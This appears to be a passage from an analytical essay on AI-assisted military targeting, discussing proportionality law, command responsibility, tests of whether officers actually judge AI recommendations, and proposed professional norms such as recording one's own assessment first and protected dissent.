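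Armed forces have nevertheless used fixed numbers. In Iraq, American commanders needed approval from a higher level for any strike expected to kill more civilians than a set number, called the cut-off value. This value determined who had to decide and wasn't supposed to settle whether the deaths were excessive. But staff who have planned many strikes just below a limit may start to treat the limit as permission. The reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant in Gaza carries the same risk.

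In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. Its judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This standard allows for honest mistakes, but an officer who approves a package in two seconds has hardly made reasonable use of the information in it.

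The commander may rely on an analyst's identification, a lawyer's advice and a computer's estimate of the blast. She can't hand over the comparison of harm and advantage to the software. A model trained on the decisions of good commanders might make this comparison more consistently than a tired officer, but nobody has a set of correct answers for checking its decision about a new kind of case, and a model can't be held accountable if the decision was unlawful.

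For the same reason, an examiner can't mark an officer's proportionality assessment right or wrong, but she can test whether it responds to the facts that the rule makes relevant. She could keep the software's recommendation the same and vary the number of workers (two or 40) and the state of the launcher (loaded or broken). An officer who approves the strike in all four versions, including 40 deaths for a broken launcher, is probably not weighing the deaths against the military advantage.

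### The argument for measuring judgement

The argument has three premises:

1. Holding a commander responsible for an attack presupposes that she judged it.
2. A commander can approve an attack without judging it.
3. Measures can reveal when this happens.

Therefore, armed forces should measure judgement.

The first premise is too strong. Under the international law doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander is answerable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A commander who should have known can't defend herself by proving that she paid no attention. The US Army goes further and holds commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Both kinds of responsibility presuppose that the commander had a duty to judge and a fair chance to do it.

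One war crime may be an exception. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. A footnote in the court's Elements of Crimes adds that the attacker must have made this value judgement. If the footnote is read literally, an officer who studied the target, found the harm excessive and attacked anyway could be guilty, while one who never considered the question could not. Lawyers disagree about this reading, but if it is correct, a force that lets approval become a formality also makes its officers harder to prosecute for this crime.

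The second premise is easier to defend. The Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval is an example, if he was telling the truth. But approving without judging isn't always a fault. A general who signs a list is entitled to rely on staff who have examined it properly. The danger is that everyone relies on someone else. An analyst identifies the truck, a lawyer checks the list of protected sites, an officer picks the bomb and the commander signs. All four may have done their jobs even though nobody compared the workers' lives with the value of the launcher. INSS warns that growing autonomy spreads authority across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it less clear who answers for the result. A measure therefore has to establish who made the comparison, as well as whether the last person was paying attention.

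The third premise holds much better for groups than for individuals. Seeded errors can show that analysts approve more wrong labels under a quota, but rarely why a particular analyst approved the label on a particular truck.

The conclusion follows only if measurement is also worth the resources it takes and nothing simpler would do. A commander can divide her staff's hours by the number of targets. If that leaves 20 seconds for each target, she needs no experiment to know that they can't weigh five deaths against a launcher in that time. Tests with seeded errors are more useful where people seem to have enough time and information but may still not be judging for themselves.

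Measuring independent judgement also requires staff, and the Pentagon may not have enough of them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the US Government Accountability Office of 10 military AI projects out of more than 300. Three of the 10 officials the office surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, where officials don't know whether anyone will monitor the software, plans to monitor its users seem unlikely.

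### Objections to scoring officers

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the system and the people who built it. The Straits Times column *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, which quotes Elish, adds that blaming the person who made the final decision may be unfair and may not lead anyone to fix the system.

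Test scores could make it easier to blame an analyst for errors caused by working conditions. After a wrong strike, a headquarters could reveal that the analyst had missed 12 of 20 seeded errors in training, and leave its quota unchanged. To prevent this, examiners should test the conditions as well as the person. Suppose ten colleagues working at the same pace miss an average of 11 of the same errors, but only two when they have five minutes for each image and a second sensor. About nine of the analyst's 12 misses would then be due to the conditions, and the record would count against whoever set the pace. Two more would be due to the difficulty of the images, and the remaining one could easily be chance.

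This protects the analyst only if the headquarters runs the comparison and discloses it. Because the headquarters also has an interest in the result, an inspector outside the chain of command should keep the data. An inquiry should not treat the share that the responsibility formula produces as a share of the blame, since guessing can raise that share and a very accurate machine can lower it.

Officers may also override recommendations for show. Suppose a command expects analysts to override at least 5 percent of recommendations, but the system is wrong only 2 percent of the time. An analyst who reviews 1,000 recommendations has to override 50. Even if she finds all 20 errors, she has to reject 30 correct recommendations to reach the target, and some of the launchers she spares may fire. A command can avoid this by setting no override target and using cases with known answers to see which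 recommendations analysts reject.

Monitoring could make officers less candid. An analyst who expects a prosecutor to read her notes may write "consistent with reporting" when she thinks "60 percent, could be pipes". Neither the commander deciding on the strike nor the investigator reviewing it later would then see her doubt. Nobody seems to have measured this effect among officers who use military AI, but the US armed forces have long dealt with a similar problem after aircraft accidents. A safety investigation can take testimony under a promise of confidentiality, and commanders can't use that testimony to discipline anyone. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence.

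Armed forces could treat test scores like confidential safety testimony, while making the logs of real strikes available to legal inquiries. This arrangement depends on officers' trust in their institution, which a single leaked score might destroy. It would also disadvantage victims' families, who would never learn how an analyst had performed in earlier tests. Publishing results for whole units, without names, would reduce this disadvantage.

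Another objection is that low independence may be appropriate when the machine is more accurate than the analyst. The students who inspected rectangles would have done better to follow the strong system every time. If a command has good evidence that most of its analysts would also do better by following the system on a particular task, it should let them defer to it on that task. The commander who adopts that policy is making her own judgement and should answer for it.

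The objection doesn't apply to proportionality, which has no accuracy rate to compare. It also assumes that the system is still as accurate as it was in testing, so even analysts who normally defer to it need enough skill to notice a decline. Airlines face a similar problem, and The Straits Times notes that they encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills.

### Certifying systems, training people and judging individuals

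How strong the evidence has to be depends on what a force does with the result.

| Use | What the evidence has to show | Evidence needed | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a system | Typical officers catch enough of its mistakes at a realistic pace | Controlled tests of many officers, repeated after major updates | A whole force adopts a system whose mistakes get through |
| Training people | Which mistakes an officer needs to practise | A modest number of cases with known answers | An officer wastes some time |
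| Judging an individual after harm | What she knew and did before this approval | Records of that decision, and how others perform in the same conditions | An innocent officer is punished, or a negligent one escapes |

To certify a system, a force has to test the software together with the people who will use it. Suppose it wants to be 95 percent confident that officers miss fewer than one in ten of the system's mistakes. If the officers catch all 29 wrong recommendations in a test, that is enough, because officers who missed 10 percent would do this less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they miss one, the test has to include 46 wrong recommendations in total. As in tests over time, the wrong recommendations should be spread across the officers.

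Few groups will do that well at the pace of a real headquarters. A more practical standard might be that staff using the system approve no more wrong targets, and reject no more genuine ones, than staff working without it. If the force published the results, legislators and allies would have better grounds for trust than a Pentagon official's statement to Bloomberg, reported by NDTV, that a human is "always in the loop".

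Training decisions require much weaker evidence than disciplinary ones. Suppose five out of 100 officers habitually approve targets without checking, and a test identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 95. It would flag four or five of the careless officers and about five of the careful ones. The test would be a good way to choose ten people for extra practice but a poor basis for discipline, since about half of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

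A better test would not solve this problem, because a score describes how an officer usually behaves, while an inquiry has to judge a single decision. Even a careful officer may approve a target unread at the end of a long night, and a mistaken strike on a bakery van may follow one of the few times a careless officer studied the target. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, although the Soviet advance he feared never came. The judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. To judge an officer using Maven in the same way, investigators would need to know what was on her screen, what else she could have opened and how long she had. Her test scores would add little, though comparing them with other officers' scores might show that most miss the same kind of error at that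 pace.

### Proposed professional norms

Professional norms could make judgement easier to see without scoring anyone. Elise Annett and James Giordano of INSS propose transparent outputs, decision logs that others can audit, and mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation. They write in a personal capacity and don't report that any force has adopted their model. Other proposals describe in more detail what the officer would do.

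Researchers who study interfaces have proposed that people record their own assessment before seeing the software's, and found that this can reduce over-reliance on the software under time pressure, at least among civilians. An analyst would enter what she thinks the object is, how sure she is and what would change her mind, and the software would lock the entry before showing its label. A commander could write down what she expects to gain from destroying a launcher before she sees where the software ranks it. The closest known military rule may be an Israeli one that, according to a spokesman, requires analysts to examine each target independently. He did not say whether they must record a view before they see the software's label.

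*Giving reasons for acceptance as well as rejection.* Approving is less work than refusing if only a refusal requires an explanation. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone equipment creates this imbalance by requiring officials who reject a request to sign an explanation and send it to a task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Unexplained delays in access to this equipment can leave troops undefended, but a similar rule for targets would push analysts towards approval.

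If a reason takes 20 seconds to write, giving one for each of 1,000 decisions would take more than five and a half hours. A headquarters could instead require written reasons for every strike that might kill civilians and for a random tenth of the other decisions.

The Pentagon has adopted a related norm for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Programmers can test code before anyone depends on it, which makes their checks easier than a targeting officer's. But a target proposed by AI could also be treated as unverified until a person has checked it.

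*Protected dissent.* Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to practise challenging a system's output. Officers might not do so on duty if they expect to suffer for an honest objection that turns out to be wrong. A force can make dissent part of somebody's job, as Israeli military intelligence did when it created a unit to argue against prevailing assessments after failing to foresee the war of 1973. The unit did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023, however. Objections also have to reach the people who decide. The analyst's record of the changes at the Minab school apparently never did. Software could attach each objection to the target, so that nobody can approve the target without seeing the objection.

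*Authority to slow down.* On US military firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire, whatever their rank. An analyst reviewing targets could have a similar right to pause the process. Annett and Giordano support the general idea, since they want deeper human involvement when the risk is high, but current policy mostly favours speed. The counter-drone memo tells commanders to treat delay itself as a risk, and in the revised targeting doctrine AI is expected to speed up operations.

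Delay is a risk, because a launcher that escapes may kill people too. A workable rule might let any reviewer hold a target for five minutes, and let the commander end the hold early if she gives a written reason. There would be no time for this against an incoming missile, so she would have to decide in advance when the crew should follow the system. For targets proposed by AI, no armed force appears to have published such a rule or publicly adopted the other three norms, though classified procedures may include some of these measures.
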